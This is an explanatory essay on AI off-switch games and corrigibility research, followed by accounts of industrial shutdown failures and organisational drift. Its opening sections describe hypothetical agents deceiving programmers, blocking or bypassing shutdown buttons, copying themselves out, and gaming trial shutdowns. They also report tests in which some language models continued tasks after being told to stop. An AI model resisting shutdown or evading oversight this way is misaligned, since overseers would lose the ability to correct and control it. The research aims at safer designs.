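With these equal stakes, the robot gains from deferring only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot is certain it is right, deferring gains it nothing, and even a small chance of human error makes bypassing the human the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also argue that a robot should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

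Later work extends the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its switch only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then do its job badly, and it would do worse the more actions it had to choose from. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

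An agent evolved to maximise a pump count might plan well but lack the uncertainty about its objective that the game requires. If it treats the count as the whole objective, it will see a manager reaching for the switch as a sign that there will be fewer pumps, not as evidence that the count is the wrong objective.

### Faulty objectives and private information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty doesn't help if the system's model of its objective contains an error. In the paper's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error and assigns the bad case a value of +54. It takes the risky action whatever the human says, and ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that obeying would lose value. A faulty system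 meets the bad case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the best possible outcome, worth 2, can make up for.

With a hard-coded stop, which the system must obey whatever it calculates, the human orders the safe action and shuts down any system that disobeys. The average result becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a faulty system can find a way to avoid the stop, it does so and the losses return. Carey concludes that a working switch should rely on one small, verified piece of code, not on the designers having described human values correctly. That advice suits the pump plant, where the objective is known to be incomplete.

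Even a helpful system with a correct objective can have a reason to bypass its overseer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with code that will delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. Each combination is equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they know. Running the code has these values:

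| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best joint policy, the assistant bypasses the human half the time. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human only some extra information can make the assistant defer less.

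Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning about human preferences, or might doubt that deferring will reveal them. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utility functions guarantees cooperation with shutdown in an adapted single-round version of the game. Someone still has to give the agent those functions, because a search that scores only pumps does not select for them.

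### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They say it should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the press, make sure any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its normal job.

The obvious design rewards the agent for doing its job if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. The shutdown reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent gets 100 for doing the job and 20 for shutting down. Reducing the chance of a press by ten percentage points then raises the agent's expected reward by 8, so it has a reason to deceive its programmers or block the button. If it gets 150 for shutting down, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, and might do harm to alarm them.

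They therefore examine a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the payment for shutting down so that the agent expects the same total either way:

payment = S + E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

N is the value of the normal job, S is the value of shutting down properly, and E is the agent's expectation given its first action. They prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and won't give up any value from its normal job just to change the chance of a press.

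But it also won't give up anything to keep the switch working. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the shutdown signal, because the adjustment compensates it if they don't.

An example with a coin shows a stranger fault. The agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values its plans as if nobody will press the button, and once the arm is built, an unpressed button means heads. So it values building the arm at 10 and builds it, though the arm has no effect on the coin.

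Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose accepting one of the faults and building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown, and if it gained a dangerous ability, it might use that ability to reach its own off switch, which would alert its makers. The obvious problem is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but they argue that designers can overcome this.

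### Whether resistance is the normal case

These results show that resisting shutdown can be rational, but not that it is likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents that resist shutdown when their actions would lead to disaster and people have told them so. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running but change its preference when someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence of danger and because the agent may care about what people want.

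Thorstad also questions a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar suggesting that agents typically resist shutdown. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, however strangely that function treats new situations. Under this assumption, teaching an agent not to steal garden snakes would not make it any less likely to steal an albino one, but modern systems generalise better than that.

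Thorstad adds that some remedies make agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long they run. In Thorstad's example, such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, even when the longer run lets it collect far more coins.

His argument is most convincing for agents built on language models, which have learned a lot about human wishes. In tests in 2025 and 2026, most language models stopped when told to in most situations, but some carried on with their task. Biyani and colleagues found no model that complied in every scenario. The argument is less convincing for an agent evolved from scratch on a production count, because the count doesn't reward it for caring about a request.

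### How much protection a switch gives

In an ordinary search, the off switch is more likely to fail because nobody sees a reason to press it than because the switch itself doesn't work. If candidates run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside it, one command ends the search and the damage is mostly wasted computing time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone notices a fault in time, and a 99% chance that each of the other four requirements is met once the earlier ones are. The switch then works about 58% of the time. Making the other four perfect raises this only to 60%, so the company should spend its money on inspection.

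The off switch matters more once the winner is installed, even if the winner is a program with fixed rules. Such a program can't search for a way around a separate cut-out that removes power from the machines, although physical shutdown systems have failed in industry. It can still do damage before the cut-out acts, and selection may have left it with behavior that makes problems hard to notice.

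A capable agent with a reason to keep running can weaken every requirement at once. It can hide the problem, argue against being shut down, act before people respond, interfere with the shutdown signal or leave a copy elsewhere. Multiplying separate failure rates would then make the switch look far more reliable than it is. A switch still protects people if the agent can't reach the hardware that controls it, can't copy itself out, and can't do serious damage before somebody acts. It gives the most protection before the company connects the agent to the plant or the internet.

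The company might instead rely on the agent having no tendency to resist. It would need evidence for that, and good behaviour in trial shutdowns is weak evidence if the agent can distinguish a trial from a real shutdown, much as Ofria's organisms in effect distinguished tests from real conditions.

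## How emergency shutdowns and alarms have failed in industry

Chemical works, fuel depots and nuclear plants had emergency shutdowns long before anyone discussed off switches for AI. Their engineers estimate how often each shutdown will fail, and treat it as one of several safeguards, called protection layers, along with alarms, relief valves and walls that contain spills. Some of the worst accidents happened in ways that these estimates usually leave out.

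### How engineers estimate the chance of failure

Suppose the pump company fits a cut-out that removes power from a production line when the pressure gets too high. It may go unused for years, and a part can seize in that time without anyone knowing. Engineers therefore rate the cut-out by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when it has to act. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses this measure for safeguards that have to act no more than once a year.

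Regular tests find the hidden faults. If dangerous faults appear at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test the device every T hours, the chance of a fault between two tests is about λT. The fault then lasts for half the interval on average, so:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If a cut-out has two dangerous failures per million hours and the company tests it every year (8,760 hours), the average chance that it will fail when needed is about 0.9%. If the company tests it only every five years, that chance rises to 4.4%.

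The company could add a second, identical cut-out, so that the line is unprotected only if both have failed. Averaged over the year, the probability of this is (λT)²/3, or about 0.010%. This is slightly higher than the 0.0077% given by multiplying 0.88% by itself, because both devices are most likely to be broken at the same point in the year, just before the annual test.

This still assumes that the two devices fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both. The same dirt might clog them, or the same technician might set both wrongly. If a share β of each device's failures is of this kind, then:

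joint failure ≈ β·λT/2 + ((1 − β)·λT)²/3

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.088% and the second is 0.008%. The total is 0.096%, about nine times the figure for independent devices, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One cut-out, tested yearly | 0.88% |
| One cut-out, tested every five years | 4.4% |
| Two, tested yearly, fully independent | 0.010% |
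| Two, tested yearly, 10% common cause | 0.096% |
| Three, tested yearly, 10% common cause | 0.088% |

A third identical cut-out achieves almost nothing. HSE recommends making the safeguards different from one another, with separate power supplies and separate maintenance procedures.

An operator who has to respond to an alarm is part of the safeguard. HSE's typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system is one failure in ten, and a company that takes exceptional care with training and alarms can hope for one in a hundred at best. These figures assume reasonable conditions. In slides for a webinar on human factors, Garry Moon gives a failure rate of one in two under stress, and a nine in ten chance of failing to act correctly one minute into an emergency.

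The formula also holds only if each test leaves the device working and the device stays in service. If one test in a hundred leaves the cut-out disabled until the next test, the average chance of failure rises by one percentage point, more than doubling the 0.9%. Testing monthly instead of yearly would hardly reduce this added risk, because each test is just as likely to disable the device. If the company runs the line for three months of the year with the cut-out removed for repair, the average chance of failure is above 25%, however good the cut-out is.

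### Buncefield

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a tank overflowed with petrol at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. The 2011 report *Buncefield*, published by the Competent Authority (the two regulators responsible for such sites), explains why nothing stopped the flow.

Tank 912 had a gauge that displayed the fuel level on a screen and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. Above those levels, an independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level while petrol kept flowing in. An inventory of the tank's safeguards would have listed three alarms, but none of them sounded because they all depended on the stuck gauge.

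Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank. They were then supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped any lower. The lower position was for other customers, who used the same switch to detect low levels, and it had no purpose on Tank 912. The manufacturer didn't explain this, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without the padlock, the lever either stayed in the disabled position after a test or could fall into it.

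Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37. By the time people noticed the vapour cloud, it had spread well beyond the site. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The neighbouring industrial estate was fairly quiet at that hour on a Sunday.

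The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once every 175 hours. Under HSE's guidance, the lowest failure rate a company can claim for an ordinary control system is one failure per 100,000 hours. The gauge stuck more than 500 times as often as that, though not every sticking was dangerous. Its software could also have sounded an alarm if the level didn't move as expected, but according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), nobody seems to have set this up correctly for Tank 912 that weekend.

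The control screen had a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that.

Staff had also used tanks whose switches they knew were broken or missing. In early April 2004 they knew that the old switch on Tank 912 didn't work, but they kept using the tank, and the new switch didn't arrive until 1 July. They used Tank 911, which was very busy, without a switch for at least nine months. If a switch is missing for nine months of a year, its average probability of failure on demand for that year is at least 75%.

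### Bhopal

On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held 42 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make an insecticide. The liquid reacted with the water, heated up and turned to gas. About 40 tonnes escaped and drifted over the shantytowns beside the plant.

The plant had several safeguards against this kind of runaway reaction. The table draws on the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) and on a timeline in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (1985).

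| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid near 0°C, so that any reaction is slow | Off since June; liquid at 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn staff of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take liquid from a tank in trouble | Already held about a tonne |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Pump on standby, soda no longer checked |
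| Flare | Burn any gas that passed the scrubber | Dismantled for maintenance |

The five safeguards didn't fail independently. If they had, and each had failed one time in ten, all five would have failed together only once in every 100,000 times they were needed. Without refrigeration, the tank was warm enough to keep the temperature alarm ringing constantly, so staff disconnected it instead of resetting it to go off at a higher temperature. The plant put the scrubber's pump on standby when it stopped making methyl isocyanate in October, even though the tanks still held some. A cost-cutting programme had also reduced maintenance and inspections across the plant.

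Some of the safeguards would have been inadequate even if they had worked perfectly. The scrubber was too small for the amount of gas. Workers sprayed water to dilute the cloud, but the jets reached a height of only about 10 metres, and the gas was escaping at 40 metres. The public siren started around 2:30 am, two hours after the plant's own alarm, and by then nearly all the gas had escaped.

Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The Supreme Court of India (2023) cites an official count of 2,660 from 1988. The French ministry gives a later state government figure of 3,787, and Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* reports 5,295 deaths in official records. Other estimates range from 5,000 to 25,000. More than half a million people were injured.

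People still argue about where the water came from. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the official Indian investigation accepts that it entered by accident while workers were washing out filters more than a hundred metres away. Union Carbide argued that somebody had connected a water line directly to the tank, either as sabotage or by mistake. The answer matters a great deal for assigning blame, but the safeguards should have dealt with the reaction whatever started it. The official report also criticised the plant's design, citing "insufficient caution in design" and a lack of means to dispose of unstable material quickly, according to a news item reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education (1985).

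### Chernobyl

The switch at Buncefield would have stopped the flow if somebody had fitted a padlock. The shutdown system at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, activated when the operator pressed the button on 26 April 1986, but it probably made the accident worse.

Neutrons sustain the chain reaction that produces a reactor's power. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so lowering them into the core should stop the reaction. In this type of reactor, most rods also had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with water below the graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the rod's channel, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

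This did little harm as long as enough rods were already partly inserted. But that night the operators planned to test the turbine generator with the reactor at 700 megawatts. They couldn't get the power above about 200 and went ahead anyway, with almost all the rods raised. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40, alarms for rapidly rising power came on three seconds later, and the reactor was destroyed within a minute.

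About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths are much less certain. A group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated up to 4,000 such deaths among the most heavily exposed people, while some estimates for all of Europe run to tens of thousands.

Investigators don't agree on exactly what set off the surge. The pumps were slowing down, which let more of the cooling water turn to steam, and in this reactor more steam sped up the reaction. That alone might have caused the surge. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". It corrects the group's 1986 report, which relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators almost entirely and didn't mention the flaw in the rods.

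Engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur. The operating rules required a minimum number of rods in the core, but staff understood this as a way of keeping the power evenly spread. The documents did not explain that with too few rods inserted, the emergency system could increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it.

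A figure for failure on demand would not have included this, because the rods weren't broken and did what their design made them do. A routine test with some of them partly inserted could have gone well. The pump company might make a similar mistake if it tested its cut-out fifty times at low flow and never found out that cutting the power at full flow sends a pressure surge through the pipes.

### Therac-25

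The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and accounts usually attribute three deaths to them. Only eleven machines were in use. Unlike the other three accidents, this one had no official investigation (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

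The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier sold the Therac-20. That machine had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked without the computer and blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same protection. The program that set up the treatment now also had to detect dangerous settings, so a single error could both cause an overdose and keep the program from blocking it.

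The software contained errors of this kind. It ran several tasks at once, and they shared data without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task acted first. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 contained the same error that led to two deaths in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks kept the error from hurting anyone.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to "computer selects wrong energy" and four in a billion to "computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis also assumed, correctly, that software doesn't wear out. But the formula λT/2 describes faults that develop over time, so it doesn't cover a programming error, which is present from the first day and has the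 same effect whenever the same conditions return. A second copy of the program would contain it too, so the common-cause share for that error would be 100%.

AECL's responses to the early accidents also show how hard it can be to notice that a safeguard has failed. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told users the machine was safer. In December a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient. AECL wrote to the hospital in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible. The first overdose in Tyler followed in March. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but the hospital couldn't find one and returned the machine to service on 7 April. It overdosed another patient four days later.

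AECL's changes in 1987 included a separate hardware circuit that halts the beam after a single pulse of dangerously strong radiation, no matter which software error caused the pulse.

### The Health and Safety Executive's study of 34 incidents

Four famous accidents can't show which kinds of mistake are most common. The usual source on this is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet about control system failures. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports the results. The right-hand column gives the number of incidents each percentage implies.

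| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification describes what a system has to do and under what conditions. The largest group of incidents therefore began with a bad description of the task, before anyone had built anything. Leveson and Turner similarly write that most accidents involving computers came from software requirements that omitted something or mishandled some condition, rather than from coding errors. They regard the Therac-25 accidents as unusual because coding errors were involved.

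In *What Went Wrong?*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gives an example that is also relevant to fitness functions. As O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control* describes it, a plant used a low-pressure alarm to check that water was available for fighting fires. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. A more sensitive alarm wouldn't have helped, because it would still have measured pressure, which was only a proxy for having water.

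A company that writes an objective for an evolutionary search has a worse version of this problem. The gap in the fire alarm did no harm until somebody accidentally closed the wrong valve, but selection can find a gap without such an accident.

Seven of the 34 incidents, shown in the second row of the table, came from changes that people made after a system was running. This matters for objectives too, because users of evolutionary search rely on revising them. If the pump company changes its fitness function and installs the new winner, the safety checks on the old winner are little evidence that the new one is safe.

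The percentages deserve less confidence than they usually get. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the 44% would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and they weren't a random sample. The booklet is meant to raise awareness by showing that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it favours cases in which somebody made a clear mistake. The incident analysis is also old, since it dates from the first edition in 1995 and the 2003 edition left it unchanged, although HSE maintains that the lessons still apply.

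The choice of one primary cause for each incident is also partly subjective. The switch failure at Buncefield could be classified under design, because the switch had a dangerous position that nobody needed. It could equally be classified under installation, because the padlock was missing, or under maintenance, because tests left the lever loose. Leveson and Turner think attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake.

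HSE intended to replace the study with one that covered more incidents, according to a paper by the consultancy Adelard (2002), which describes a project to prepare for it. That project led to HSE's *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems*, which offers a scheme for analysing incidents and some worked examples, but no new version of the table. A trade article from the Society of Operations Engineers (SOE) mentions a later HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents, which found that they almost always had more than one cause. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) still calls the original study one of the most cited publications in its field.

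### Shutdowns that worked

All this evidence comes from failures, and investigators rarely study a shutdown that works. Suppose 10,000 tanks each come close to overflowing once a year, and each has a switch that fails 0.9% of the times it is needed. The switches would prevent about 9,900 spills a year and fail to prevent about 90. Investigators would write reports on the 90, and someone who read only those reports might think the switches were useless.

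Measuring the success rate is difficult because good safeguards seldom have to act. If a type of switch has never failed in n demands, engineers can be 95% confident that its chance of failure is below roughly 3/n. Confirming a figure of 0.9% this way would take about 340 demands without a failure, or more than three centuries for one switch that faces one demand a year. Companies therefore pool records from many similar devices or test the parts separately, but both methods can miss a problem that arises only in one plant or in one unusual state, as at Chernobyl.

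Buncefield gives a rough idea of how often people caught a fault. If the final night was one of the 14 times that the gauge stuck, then supervisors or technicians dealt with it the other 13 times. That is a failure rate of about 7%, close to HSE's typical figure of one in ten for an operator. It overstates how well they did, since the tank wasn't always filling when the gauge stuck. But it suggests that staff prevented trouble several times that autumn through ordinary attention, while the switch that should have backed them up was unreliable.

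The Therac-20's interlocks are a clearer case of a safeguard that worked. They protected patients so well that AECL learned of the machine's software problems only after the Therac-25 accidents. By then AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software routines in the Therac-25, without the interlocks that had kept their faults from harming patients.

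## How organisations come to accept weaker safeguards

Staff at Buncefield kept filling tanks whose high-level switches they knew were broken, and managers at Bhopal let one safeguard after another lapse. Neither site gave up its protection in a single decision. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how organisations reach this state and whether good management can prevent it.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

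At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 am on 28 March 1979. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction. So far everything had worked as designed. But the relief valve should have closed five seconds after the rods dropped, and instead it stuck open and let out cooling water, which nuclear fuel still needs after a shutdown.

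A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had been cut, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. The light showed the control system's command to the valve, not the valve's position.

The reactor also had no gauge for the level of water covering the core, so operators judged it by the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. As the reactor lost water, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressuriser, raising the level there. The operators had learned in training never to let that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. About 100 alarms went off within minutes. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident had no detectable health effects.

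In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident. He blamed two features of the plant, complex interactions and tight coupling. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, explains that a system is complex in Perrow's sense when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. In a tightly coupled system, a process that has started must finish within a certain time, so people have little chance to stop and think. Perrow called accidents that result from these features "normal", meaning that the design makes them inevitable. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* notes that such accidents start only when small local failures occur, then spread and combine.

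The theory predicts that such accidents will happen even at well-run plants. It also predicts that extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. For example, the valve that drained the reactor was there to protect it from high pressure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow to AI has to say which interactions matter. The pump company's search is loosely coupled while it runs in a simulator, because managers can pause it between generations and lose only time. The coupling becomes tight when the company installs the winning program on a line where a pressure surge reaches the next pump in seconds.

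### What critics say of Perrow

Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts poorly and is wrong in some crucial respects. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* gives two reasons why the theory may also be impossible to refute. A clean record never rules out a future accident, and an analyst can change whether an accident counts as normal by redrawing the system's boundaries.

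Another objection is that an inevitable accident may be too far off to matter. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, take this point from Shrivastava and colleagues. If a type of plant has one major accident per 10,000 years of operation, a single plant that runs for 40 years has a 0.4% chance of one. But among 400 such plants, the chance of at least one accident is 80%, so the owner of one plant has more reason to accept the objection than a regulator does.

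Three Mile Island also fits the theory less well than Perrow's account suggests. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. In one of these incidents, at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, the level in the pressuriser rose misleadingly, as it later did at Three Mile Island. A senior engineer at the company then warned, 13 months before the accident, that operators needed more precise instructions. According to the commission, this warning could have prevented the accident but "fell between the cracks".

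At least one person had therefore foreseen the kind of interaction that is supposed to be unforeseeable. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think this is typical. They call it a common misconception that disasters are freak results of complexity, because in the cases they examine, people knew about the hazards beforehand and didn't act.

### High-reliability organisations

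Partly in reaction to Perrow, researchers including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and electricity grids. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their findings. These organisations investigate every near miss, and treat a period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They have people with different expertise interpret the same event. A small group always keeps track of what the system is doing, teams practise dealing with surprises, and anyone can halt operations.

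Perrow argued that a complex, tightly coupled system needs central control to coordinate everyone's actions and local control to let operators respond quickly to what they see, but that the two are incompatible. The high-reliability researchers replied that an organisation can have both if it sets goals and training centrally but leaves decisions to the people on the spot.

Their theory predicts that a hazardous system can run safely for a very long time if people keep paying attention to small irregularities. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Some careless organisations might have the same habits. Some of the good records might also be luck, since twenty years without a major accident is compatible with a true rate as high as one every seven years.

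Copying the habits may not work either. Kroll and colleagues warn against assuming that managers can install a safety culture. They cite experiments in which a team member had to argue against the group. The dissent had little effect when the others knew it was an exercise.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it can't be highly reliable. At 15 public events, South Wales police used face recognition that correctly identified 234 wanted people and gave 2,451 false alarms. Staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that rate of false alarms, but an officer confronting a possibly armed suspect could not.

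### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and they were worried about the seals. Managers overruled them.

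The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and concluded that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. NASA had once required evidence that a launch was safe. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and this pressure gradually reversed the burden of proof, until anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety rule the normalisation of deviance.

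The reasoning fails because a run of successes is weak evidence of a low risk. The shuttle had already flown 24 times. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Flights in warmer weather were also poor evidence that a launch in freezing conditions would be safe.

The pump company could drift in the same way. Suppose the line needs the cut-out from the earlier example about once a year, at random times. The company starts by testing the cut-out every year. After each interval without an accident, the managers double the time until the next test.

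| Time until next test | Chance of failure on demand | Chance of no accident up to the end of this interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9% | 99% |
| 2 years | 1.8% | 97% |
| 4 years | 3.5% | 92% |
| 8 years | 7.0% | 82% |

After 15 years the cut-out is eight times as likely to fail when needed, yet four in five companies that kept extending the interval would have had no accident. Each interval without an accident would have seemed to justify extending the next one.

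### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design to compete with a new Airbus, and this changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing first designed MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. In both crashes, MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots couldn't override it.

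The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Boeing also argued that the software had worked well in a military tanker, but Kroll and colleagues note that the airliner differed in key ways that pilots didn't know about. The makers of the Therac-25 had similarly trusted software that had seemed safe in an earlier machine.

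The case only partly fits Vaughan's theory. She described people who no longer saw the danger, whereas Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns. The difference affects the remedy, because training people to recognise drift does little good if they already see the danger and the company rewards them for carrying on.

### Where the theories conflict

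| Theory | What it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Major accidents even at well-run sites | Simpler and slower systems |
| High-reliability organisations | Long safe records where people chase small irregularities | Training, rehearsal, authority to halt |
| Normalisation of deviance | Rising risk during quiet periods | Independent checks against the original rule |

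The theories differ most on extra safeguards and long safety records. High-reliability organisations use overlapping checks, but Perrow would expect those checks to add complexity. High-reliability researchers cite long safety records as their main evidence that good practice works, whereas in Vaughan's theory standards slip when an organisation has such a record.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that reconciles the theories by looking at different stages in an organisation's life. A site may start with good procedures and follow them. Daily practice then moves away from the written rules. This causes no trouble while work is routine, but the staff can no longer act together quickly when an emergency requires it.

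Three Mile Island shows how drift and complexity can combine. The design made the reactor's state hard to read, and a tolerated leak made one of the few good clues unreliable. That clue was the temperature of a pipe below the relief valve, which got hot when the valve was open. One written procedure required staff to close a backup valve if the pipe reached 130°F, but a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew were used to readings near 200°F. When the temperature reached 285°F on the night of the accident, they dismissed it as leftover heat. Closing the backup valve early would have kept the accident minor.

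### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation is evidence against the view that safeguards usually weaken over time. Flying has become much safer over the past half-century, even though airlines compete hard and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the crew works out what is wrong. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, reports these figures from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra.

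| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

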